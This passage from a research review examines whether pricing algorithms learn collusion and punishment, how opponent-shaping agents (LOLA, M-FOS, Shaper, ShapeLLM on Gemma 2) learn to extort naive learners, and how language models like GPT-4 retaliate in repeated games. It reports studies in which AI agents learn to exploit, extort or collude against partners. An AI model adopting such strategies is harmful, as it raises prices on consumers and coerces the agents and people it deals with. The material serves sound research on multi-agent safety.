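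They accept that such behaviour can occur in an equilibrium, as it does among the prisoners who punish anyone for turning down the heat. Calvano and colleagues had already found signs of the same behaviour. They mapped how one trained pair's prices would move from every possible starting combination. From every combination except the one the pair had settled on, prices first moved to low levels and then climbed back.

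The deterrent effect therefore survives the objection, but the algorithms have learned to react to departures from a familiar pair of prices, whether or not those departures harm them. This still counts as retaliation, but designers who want agents to defend themselves against exploitation cannot assume that it will spare an agent that tries to make both sides better off.

### Whether the learned strategies are equilibria

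Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplified the market by allowing only the competitive price and the monopoly price, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of about 0.37, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.12. They trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms. Both algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of pairs, learned grim trigger in 2.4%, and always charged the competitive price in 3.6%. The other 53% or so ended with strategies that were not best replies to each other. Across all pairs, both algorithms charged the monopoly price in about 75% of periods, more than the pairs that reached a punishment-based equilibrium could account for.

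This is strong evidence against the claim that Q-learners systematically learn to collude, but it also confirms that a large minority learn punishing strategies that form an equilibrium. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also uses a simplified market, the most successful Q-learners likewise play win-stay, lose-shift.

The timing supports the view that these agents learned from one another's reactions. A rival that mostly prices at random cannot punish consistently. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the rate of random choice falls below about 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift only below about 29%. In their simulations, the rate reached these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods, and each strategy started to spread at about those times.

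They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium. Suppose firm A charges the low price only after it has undercut firm B, and B charges the low price only after A has undercut it. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses overall if the discount factor is above about 0.27, so the result looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. The strategies are not an equilibrium because A keeps charging the high price when B cuts its own, so B could undercut A for ever.

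The example shows that testing one member of a pair is not enough, but it is unlikely to explain the results of Calvano and colleagues. Their two firms start out identical, so in pairs like this the forced cut would fall on the firm in B's position about half the time, and those cuts would be profitable. Since fewer than 5% of the forced cuts were profitable, such pairs can have made up at most about a tenth of the total. Den Boer and colleagues also object that small losses relative to the best reply show only that the algorithms are near some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. But at prices well above the competitive level, a near-equilibrium has to include some reaction that makes undercutting unattractive.

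### What the profit gain leaves out

Two firms that always charged the monopoly price would have a profit gain of 1, even though neither would ever punish the other. Den Boer and colleagues rightly conclude that the profit gain does not measure collusion. The profit gain also depends on which prices the designer allows. Most of the 15 prices in the original market are above the competitive price, so two firms that picked prices at random would earn about 0.28 each, a profit gain of about 0.50. If the range of prices were centred on the competitive price, the same two firms would earn 22% less than the competitive profit.

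This matters a lot for profits during training, when the algorithms price mostly at random. It matters less for the profit gain of 0.85 that they reach after training, since random choice has almost stopped by then. Calvano and colleagues also extended the price range down to just below cost, and the trained algorithms still had a profit gain above 0.60.

A more damaging criticism is that the algorithms learn so slowly that the firm would gain almost nothing from their eventual success. They need hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, but with a discount factor of 0.95, all the profits after the first 165 periods together contribute less than 0.1% of the total that the firm supposedly wants to maximise. A discount factor closer to 1 would give later profits more weight, but in the two-price market the collusive equilibria disappeared as the factor approached 1.

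Firms might also prefer software other than Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a simple method that charges a price more often if that price has earned well in the past and ignores the rival's previous price. At a discount factor of 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learner had a discounted profit gain of 0.62 if it used Exp3 and 0.49 if it used Q-learning. The Q-learner's own gain fell from 0.49 to 0.26 when its rival switched to Exp3. These figures cover mainly the long training phase, so they provide little evidence about whether a fully trained Q-learner punishes. But they make it doubtful that two competing firms would independently choose Q-learning and train it together from scratch.

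In the milder journal version of the paper, Den Boer and colleagues say that whether autonomous collusion is a threat "remains to be seen." According to the abstract in the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026), Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. The researchers add that the two algorithms must start at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement to arrange it.

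### Learning errors as the cause of high prices

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that the high prices and the apparent punishment are both side effects of the algorithms learning at the same time, and that neither causes the other. At the start of training, each algorithm estimates the value of its prices while its rival chooses at random. The best price against such a rival in the original market is about 1.58, above the competitive price of 1.47. Later, both algorithms experiment less, but their early estimates persist because each new experience changes them only slightly. An algorithm may therefore fail to discover that it could gain by undercutting its rival.

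Lambin reports that a memoryless version of the original algorithms also reaches prices above the competitive level, so high prices can evidently arise without any threat of punishment. The result conflicts with the very small gains Calvano and colleagues found without memory, but it fits the cooperation Banchio and Mantegazza found among memoryless Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma.

His explanation works less well for the final strategies of algorithms with memory. Their profits averaged only 0.2% below the best possible, and the gap would have been much larger if they had overlooked a profitable way to undercut. Both accounts may be partly right. Learning errors could push prices up during training, and the rival's reactions could then make it unprofitable to lower them. Removing memory throughout training tests whether prices can rise without punishment, but not what keeps them high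 when algorithms have memory.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) showed that the way an algorithm learns also affects prices. Some of the algorithms learned only from the price they had charged, while others also worked out what they would have earned at other prices. When the algorithms gave no weight to future profits, those that considered other prices ended up charging competitive prices, and those that didn't charged more. The threat of punishment cannot have kept those prices up, because it only deters an algorithm that gives weight to future profits.

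In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish between random and mechanical exploration. An algorithm explores mechanically if, for example, its table starts with very high values, so that it tries each price in turn as the earlier ones earn less than those values. They attribute the difference between these results and the earlier literature to mechanical exploration, and maintain that algorithms that explore randomly learn genuine collusion. The distinction is reasonable, but it also casts doubt on one of their own earlier checks. In 2020 they reported that algorithms with very high starting values and no random exploration learned to collude almost perfectly, but the profit gain alone is not enough to tell whether that collusion was genuine.

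Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones in simulations. This counts against the idea that punishment makes the trained algorithms hard to exploit. They suggest that better algorithms may sometimes reduce apparent collusion. Calvano and colleagues' calculation of best replies bounds what an opponent can gain from a fully trained partner with a fixed strategy, but it does not rule out exploitation while the partner is still learning or after it meets an opponent it did not train with.

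### High prices with and without deterrence

More recent algorithms can learn to charge high prices without learning to punish, though the early debate often treated the two together. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used the same market but replaced Q-learning with methods based on neural networks. One of them, proximal policy optimisation, reached a profit gain above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally, so a rival could have undercut it without being punished.

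Most of Frick's experiments used soft actor-critic, a method in which one network chooses prices and another estimates their long-run value. It can choose any price in the range, and each experience also changes its estimates for similar prices, so it learns faster than a method that stores each estimate separately in a table. It maximises average profit, which avoids using a discount factor that makes later profits worthless. Training took 50,000 periods, or about six years if each period lasts an hour, which is much faster than Q-learning but still slow for a real firm.

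Frick ran 100 simulations and then forced each algorithm in turn to cut its price for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval, 30% to 43%). In those cases the rival cut its price for one period, and both then gradually returned to higher prices. In one pair Frick examined closely, small deviations led back to the high price, while larger ones left both algorithms near the competitive price. When he repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so. In about 20% of the simulations in which the cut was profitable, the algorithms still punished it, but too weakly to deter it.

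The 36% figure needs careful interpretation, because the proportion was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A firm charging roughly the competitive price gains little or nothing by cutting it, so an unprofitable cut at that price is not a sign of collusion. The price paths after the cut are better evidence of punishment than the percentage.

The small gains from the profitable price cuts are not evidence that punishment nearly deterred them. Frick reports gains of typically hundredths of a percent, averaged over 100 periods. The mean profit gain in his simulations was about 0.30, which corresponds to a price of about 1.56 in this market. By the demand formula, the best undercut from that price raises profit by only about 1% in a single period, or 0.01% averaged over 100 periods, even if the rival never reacts. Showing deterrence requires comparing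 the actual gain with the gain against a rival that ignores the cut.

Of the nine pricing studies that Pai and colleagues list, six included forced deviations. Pai and colleagues judge that only tabular Q-learners with a short memory had shown credible punishment, and that the reactions of neural-network agents were mostly weak or absent. Frick's successful runs are an exception. The results for Q-learners also extend to less predictable markets. Pai and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Calvano and co-authors in which random changes in demand made it hard to tell whether a rival had cut its price. The algorithms still kept prices high, but price wars also broke out when demand happened to be low. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), algorithms can see changes in demand, which makes undercutting more tempting in a boom, but strategies that punish deviations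 still sustain high prices.

High prices are the most robust finding, and they often arise without punishment. Many Q-learners with memory also react to a rival's price cut, though they may react to a price rise in the same way. There is good evidence that this reaction deters undercutting among Q-learners that have trained together for a very long time, but with soft actor-critic the evidence covers only a minority of runs. In all these cases, the agents discovered the behaviour in training.

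Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Frick cites a 2023 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase took a couple of years. This pattern is consistent with collusion, but we cannot tell from margins alone how the software would have responded to a price cut.

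## Agents that learn to extort other learners

The pricing algorithms learned to react to each other's prices, but they did not account for their influence on what their rivals would learn. Each was a naive learner, an agent that improves its own reward and treats the other players as a fixed part of the environment. A naive learner shifts towards whatever currently increases its reward, so a partner can teach it to act in ways that benefit the partner. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and their experiments contain some of the clearest cases of agents learning extortion by themselves.

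### A strategy that fixes both players' shares

The extortion in question has an exact mathematical form. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could secure one player an unfair share whatever the other did. Press and Dyson proved them wrong in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). With the standard payoffs, their extortionate zero-determinant strategies enforce the equation

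(own payoff − 1) = χ × (other's payoff − 1)

Both payoffs are averages over a long game, and 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ equals 1 for tit-for-tat, which is the fair case. At χ = 3, the extorter gains three times as much over mutual defection as its victim does.

One strategy with χ = 3 remembers only the last round and cooperates with the probabilities in the second column below.

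| Last round (extorter's move, victim's move) | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from last round | (Extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (victim's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus the move it has just made, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling. The last column is exactly 26 times the third in every row, so it must also average zero, which is the equation above with χ = 3. The victim's behaviour affects how often each row occurs, but the equation holds whatever the victim does.

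If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in a share c of rounds, where c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. The victim gets 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 per round. The extorter gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Complying is still the victim's best reply. A victim that always defects ends up with 1, because the extorter never cooperates after mutual defection. One that cooperates at random half the time gets about 1.52. One that always cooperates gets 21/11, or about 1.91, which is the highest victim's payoff that both satisfies the equation and is possible in the game. Every step towards compliance raises the victim's payoff, so a learner that adjusts its strategy to increase its payoff will move towards compliance.

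Two players who both used this strategy as a fixed rule would each get only 1, because each would have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything.

### Adding the partner's next learning step

Press and Dyson derived their strategies on paper. The first well-known learning method to shape an opponent came from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, usually shortened to LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the total discounted rewards that the agents can expect. A naive learner moves its parameters in the direction that most increases its own value, with a step size α:

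θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ means the rate of change with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the value it will have after its partner's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as constant, and obtain the LOLA update:

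θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term shapes the partner's learning. Its first factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how the agent's value would change if the partner behaved differently. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how the agent's policy changes what the partner has an incentive to learn. Together they push the agent towards policies that lead its partner to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

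A small example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability c in every round. The agent cooperates with probability ½ + t/2 after the partner has cooperated and ½ − t/2 after it has defected, so the agent ignores the partner at t = 0 and copies it at t = 1. Both start by moving at random, with t = 0 and c = ½. With the standard payoffs, averaged over the long run, a small change in t doesn't affect the agent's payoff, because the agent still cooperates half the time. A naive learner would therefore not change t. But the agent's payoff rises at a rate of 3.5 as c increases, and the partner's incentive to increase c rises at a rate of 3.5 as t increases. The shaping term is therefore 3.5 × 3.5 × η = 12.25η, so the agent increases t and becomes more reciprocal. While c is ½, the partner's incentive to increase c is 3.5t − 1.5, so the partner starts learning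 to cooperate once t exceeds about 0.43.

When both agents use LOLA, both have this reason to reciprocate, and each gets a higher payoff by cooperating with a reciprocating partner. Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a game that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator and −3 for cooperating with a defector. The agents remembered one round, and δ was 0.96. Over 50 runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. The naive learners also scored 21% on the measure of tit-for-tat although they hardly ever cooperated, so the payoffs are better evidence than the tit-for-tat scores.

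A LOLA agent playing a naive learner averaged −1.28, while the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent's improvement was about 1.6 times as large. This is mild extortion, and it came from the same learning rule that produced tit-for-tat when two LOLA agents played each other.

The original LOLA method requires access to the partner's parameters. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid, and each harms the other by collecting coins of the other's colour. LOLA agents with access to the partner's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from the partner's behaviour.

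### Learning from a long series of updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the horizon to 100 episodes of the partner's learning. In its method, M-FOS, the partner updates its policy after every episode, and an outer policy chooses the shaper's next policy based on the ones both agents just used. Training rewards the outer policy for the shaper's total payoff over all 100 episodes, so it can accept early losses if they lead the partner to learn something exploitable. M-FOS doesn't require knowledge of the partner's learning rule.

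M-FOS exploited naive learners far more than LOLA did. In the game with payoffs from −3 to 0, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. The naive learner did worse than the −2 it could have had by always defecting, an outcome that Press and Dyson's strategies cannot produce. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner became cooperative. It then kept switching between an extortionate policy and defection, and the partner's gradual updates never caught up.

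To remove this lag, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a partner that saw each new policy in advance and calculated a best reply to it over a thousand learning steps. In this setting, they found zero-determinant extortion. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and the two agents' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. Under the game's payoffs, the partner could have averaged at most −1.58, so M-FOS gained at least three times as much as its partner, relative to mutual defection.

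M-FOS also exploited LOLA when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful policies. M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA averaged −2.09. When they trained M-FOS with reinforcement learning instead, the two agents averaged −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers had not expected LOLA to rediscover tit-for-tat or M-FOS to rediscover extortion, and that M-FOS had no prior knowledge of extortion. The agents did discover these strategies, but their designers had chosen to reward them for the results of their partners' learning. The Q-learners in earlier experiments had no such objective.

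Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced the two levels of M-FOS with a single recurrent network called Shaper. They distinguish two kinds of memory. History is what has happened within the current episode, and an agent needs it to respond to a defection. Context is what has happened across episodes, and an agent can use it to tell how its partner is learning. Shaper keeps both because its memory carries over between episodes while the partner updates.

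The table compares shapers facing naive learners. Khan and colleagues used finite games and a different type of naive learner, so small differences between the studies' results mean little.

| Shaping method | Study | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (two naive learners) | Foerster and colleagues | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | −1.28 | −1.54 |
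| M-FOS | Lu and colleagues | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Shaper | Khan and colleagues | −0.1 | −2.8 |

Khan and colleagues tested the role of context by having the partner stop learning after two episodes, when a shaper should stop teaching the partner and start exploiting what it has already learned. Shaper averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. They also tried matching pennies, in which one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ. In episodes of two rounds, Shaper averaged 0.5, while a version that forgot everything between episodes averaged 0. In episodes of 100 rounds, both averaged 0.5, evidently because a long enough episode contains the information that context would otherwise supply.

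Shaping can also benefit the partner. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Shaper took most of the defection tokens early on, leaving its partner mainly with cooperation tokens, and the partner learned that cooperating brought higher rewards. Shaper received a reward of 22.4 per episode and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners trained together.

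The Coin Game turned out to be a poor test of shaping. A trained shaper could collect every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner learned nothing, and a shaper without memory did as well as Shaper. An agent can therefore earn a high payoff against a learner without having shaped what the learner does.

### When two extorters meet

Two extorters with fixed strategies end up in mutual defection, but extorters that keep learning can escape it. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents only against naive learners, then gradually replaced those opponents with other M-FOS agents. The pairs ended up playing mostly tit-for-tat, with an average reward of −1.01.

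In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that simulated agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative when they trained against each other. The researchers explain that an extortionate policy makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner, so a partner that learns becomes more cooperative. When both agents extort, each puts this pressure on the other, and both learn to extort less.

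Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, even when every agent started out always defecting. Groups with only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Their members no longer saw a partner learn from one episode to the next, so they could not discover that reciprocity could change a partner's behaviour.

The same analysis explains how LOLA agents behave. A LOLA agent simulates its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. With few simulated steps, the simulated learner stays close to that policy, so the agent adapts to the other extorter as well as trying to shape it. With many steps, the simulated learner moves away from the real partner, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that cooperation broke down in this case. When they froze one of the resulting policies and trained a new naive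 learner against it, the policy extorted that learner. The two LOLA agents therefore did poorly because each tried and failed to extort the other, although their payoffs alone would have looked much like simple defection.

LOLA assumes that its partner is naive, which is wrong whenever the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues also tried a game of chicken. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other wins 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA agents tended to go straight with high probability after a single update, which earned 0.94 against naive learners but an average of −85.96 against each other.

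Committing first is also an advantage in Chicken, as Schelling's theory predicts. M-FOS normally started from a random policy, and LOLA was already going straight by the time M-FOS could react. M-FOS averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. Mutual extortion can thus lead to cooperation when the punishment is mild, but it is dangerous when carrying out a threat would be catastrophic for both sides.

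Meulemans and colleagues' main technical contribution is a learning rule that works when naive partners learn from many parallel games at once. In a large batch, any one move has a tiny effect on what the partner learns, and earlier rules gave this effect too little weight. The new rule averages later rewards over the batch and adds up the many small effects. Both rules were tested with the same neural network. Agents trained with the new rule extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other in mixed groups, while whole groups trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. Within a training sequence, the extorters first taught their naive partners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end.

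Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which agents can punish each other directly. Two agents collect apples, which grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, and each can "zap" the other to freeze it for several steps. Agents trained with the new rule led naive partners to zap less and do more of the cleaning, though these partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. When two agents trained with the new rule met, they zapped even less and shared the cleaning more fairly.

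### Extortion through adaptation within one game

All these methods let one agent see how another learns over many episodes. The most recent work suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Neural networks that process sequences can adapt to what they observe without changing their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such networks in games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Agents had to work out during the game which type of partner they faced.

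The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then studied how this might have come about in separate stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple strategies. It learned to identify its partner during a game and adapt towards a best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent still adapted within each game and came to accept unfair terms.
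3. They took two extorters from the second stage and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

The agents reached mutual defection if they trained only against one another, or if they knew from the start of each game whom they were facing. In both cases they had no need to adapt during the game, so a partner could not extort them. This supports the proposed explanation, but the staged experiments show only that each step is possible. Mixed training may not go through the same steps in order. The evidence is also limited to small networks in one game.

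The second stage is the most important for preventing extortion. The extorter maximized its own reward, a standard kind of objective, with no term for its partner's learning. It needed only a partner that adapted during the game, as language models generally do.

### Language-model agents as shapers and victims

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied opponent shaping to language models with a method they call ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, and each move was a single token such as "C" or "D". The victim updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. After training, each pair played 100 games.

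In their prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In their game of chicken, both players lose 5 if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hares is safe. They also tried a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation, an example of changing the shaper's objective.

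| Game | Two naive learners (each) | Shaper | Victim or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a higher reward for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, the two naive learners averaged 2.00, but in each run one got about 3 and the other about 1. The shaper ensured that it always got the 3.

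The exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma is more severe than zero-determinant extortion, which leaves a complying victim better off than mutual defection. The payoffs of 3.96 for the shaper and 0.10 for the victim mean that the victim nearly always cooperated while the shaper nearly always defected. During training, the shaper first cut back its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it further, leaving little reward for compliance. We can't determine from the payoffs alone whether the shaper would still have punished a defection. That would require a forced-deviation test.

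The victim was capable of learning to defect, since two naive learners with the same settings did so in every run. The shaper's extra information does not by itself explain its success, because when Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, both players still ended up with 1. The shaper also earned at least 3.95 against victims that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

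The language model settled on mutual defection under ordinary training and learned to exploit its partner only when its reward covered several of the partner's updates. Training on that reward therefore produced the exploitation, even though the model, unlike M-FOS, may have been pretrained on text about extortion. The experiment used one small model with two possible moves. Larger models that can talk to each other might be better at shaping, or at recognising it.

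### What a victim with foresight could do

The victims in these experiments fail in two ways, and comparing two of M-FOS's opponents helps to separate them. The ordinary naive learner adapted too slowly, so M-FOS could keep changing its policy and push the learner's payoff below that of mutual defection. The partner that calculated best replies had no such lag, but M-FOS still extorted it. This partner treated each M-FOS policy as fixed and did not account for how refusing might lead M-FOS to offer better terms. Faster learning therefore protects a victim against the worst exploitation but not against extortion.

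A victim with foresight would compare complying with holding out. Against the χ = 3 extorter, refusing lowers the victim's payoff by about 0.91 per round and the extorter's by about 2.73. Suppose the extorter will switch to mutual cooperation after n rounds of refusal. The victim then gets 1 in each of those rounds and 3 in each round afterwards, which is better than getting 21/11 in every round if δⁿ is above 5/11. At δ = 0.9, the victim should be willing to refuse for up to seven rounds. According to Press and Dyson's abstract, only a player with a "theory of mind" about the opponent can do better than comply, and the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

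Anticipating an opponent's next learning step does not always protect an agent. LOLA does this, but M-FOS could still exploit it under one of the two training methods. LOLA agents also look ahead in chicken, but they crash because each expects the other to give way.

People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired participants with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extorters outscored every participant they faced, but they earned less than the generous opponents did because participants would not cooperate fully with extorters. A sense of fairness led participants to resist, as calculation might also have done. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and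 participants knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extorters earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Participants may have seen little point in punishing a program, though the longer game also gave them more time to learn that complying earned them more.

Refusing an extorter's terms can change them only if the extorter is still learning, because resistance then gives it an incentive to develop a different policy. The extorters trained by Meulemans and colleagues developed different policies when they met partners that were also trying to shape them.

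## Language models in repeated games and pricing

The Gemma models that learned to exploit their partners were trained in the game itself, but a language model can also play a repeated game without that training. The experimenter describes the rules, lists the earlier moves and asks for the next one. The model's parameters stay fixed, so if it retaliates, it did not learn to do so from the rewards of that game. The behaviour could come from its training on human text, from the later training that turned it into an assistant, from the wording of the prompt, or from reasoning about the rules on the spot.

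### GPT-4 after one defection

The best-known early result concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten-round games against other models and simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 8 each and mutual defection pays 5 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt used neutral letters for the two moves and stated the number of rounds. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

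Both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift would produce these moves. Win-stay, lose-shift would keep defecting because its first retaliation earns 10. But against a program that always defected, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times, whereas win-stay, lose-shift would have kept returning to cooperation. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperated, and also against itself. Among the best-known strategies that use just the previous round, only grim trigger fits GPT-4's moves in all these games.

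Refusing to forgive also earned GPT-4 more points against the program that defected once, because the program never retaliated. GPT-4 scored 90, while tit-for-tat would have scored 74. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. So GPT-4 did not exploit a steady cooperator by default, but it did when the prompt made clear that the other player would not retaliate.

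GPT-4 mostly remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the letters, the order of the options, the unit of payoff, the cover story and the length of the game. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating, as people tend to do in the same situation. The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. Asking the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own made mutual cooperation slightly more common, but did not raise the participants' scores in the prisoner's dilemma.

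### How forgiving other models are

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments with the standard payoffs and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from language models. In most tournaments, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models all played one another. Strategies with high scores then gained copies at the expense of the others, and this repeated for five phases. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, and this chance was given in the prompt.

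These probabilities correspond to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the first two cases but not in the third. Among the newer models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and 2% of rounds respectively, roughly in line with the theory. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of rounds, and died out in the tournament with the shortest matches.

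Payne and Alloui-Cros also recorded how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table compares these rates with those of three known strategies. It covers two tournaments in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. One included the classic strategies. In the other, three language models played one another, a random player and a program that estimated its opponent's strategy.

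| Player | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, classic opponents | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, classic opponents | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly model opponents | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
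| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly model opponents | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly model opponents | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was by far the most forgiving, and Gemini was the least. Gemini rarely went back to cooperating even after its partner had done so, so its play was closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often in one tournament as in the other, although the chance of a match ending was the same in both, so its forgiveness evidently depended on its opponents. Each tournament ran only once, so small differences between the rates mean little.

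*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a larger comparison of 25 models from seven developers, with 51,906 trials of 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds and used randomly chosen letters for the moves. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the round after their opponent cooperated or defected.

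| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

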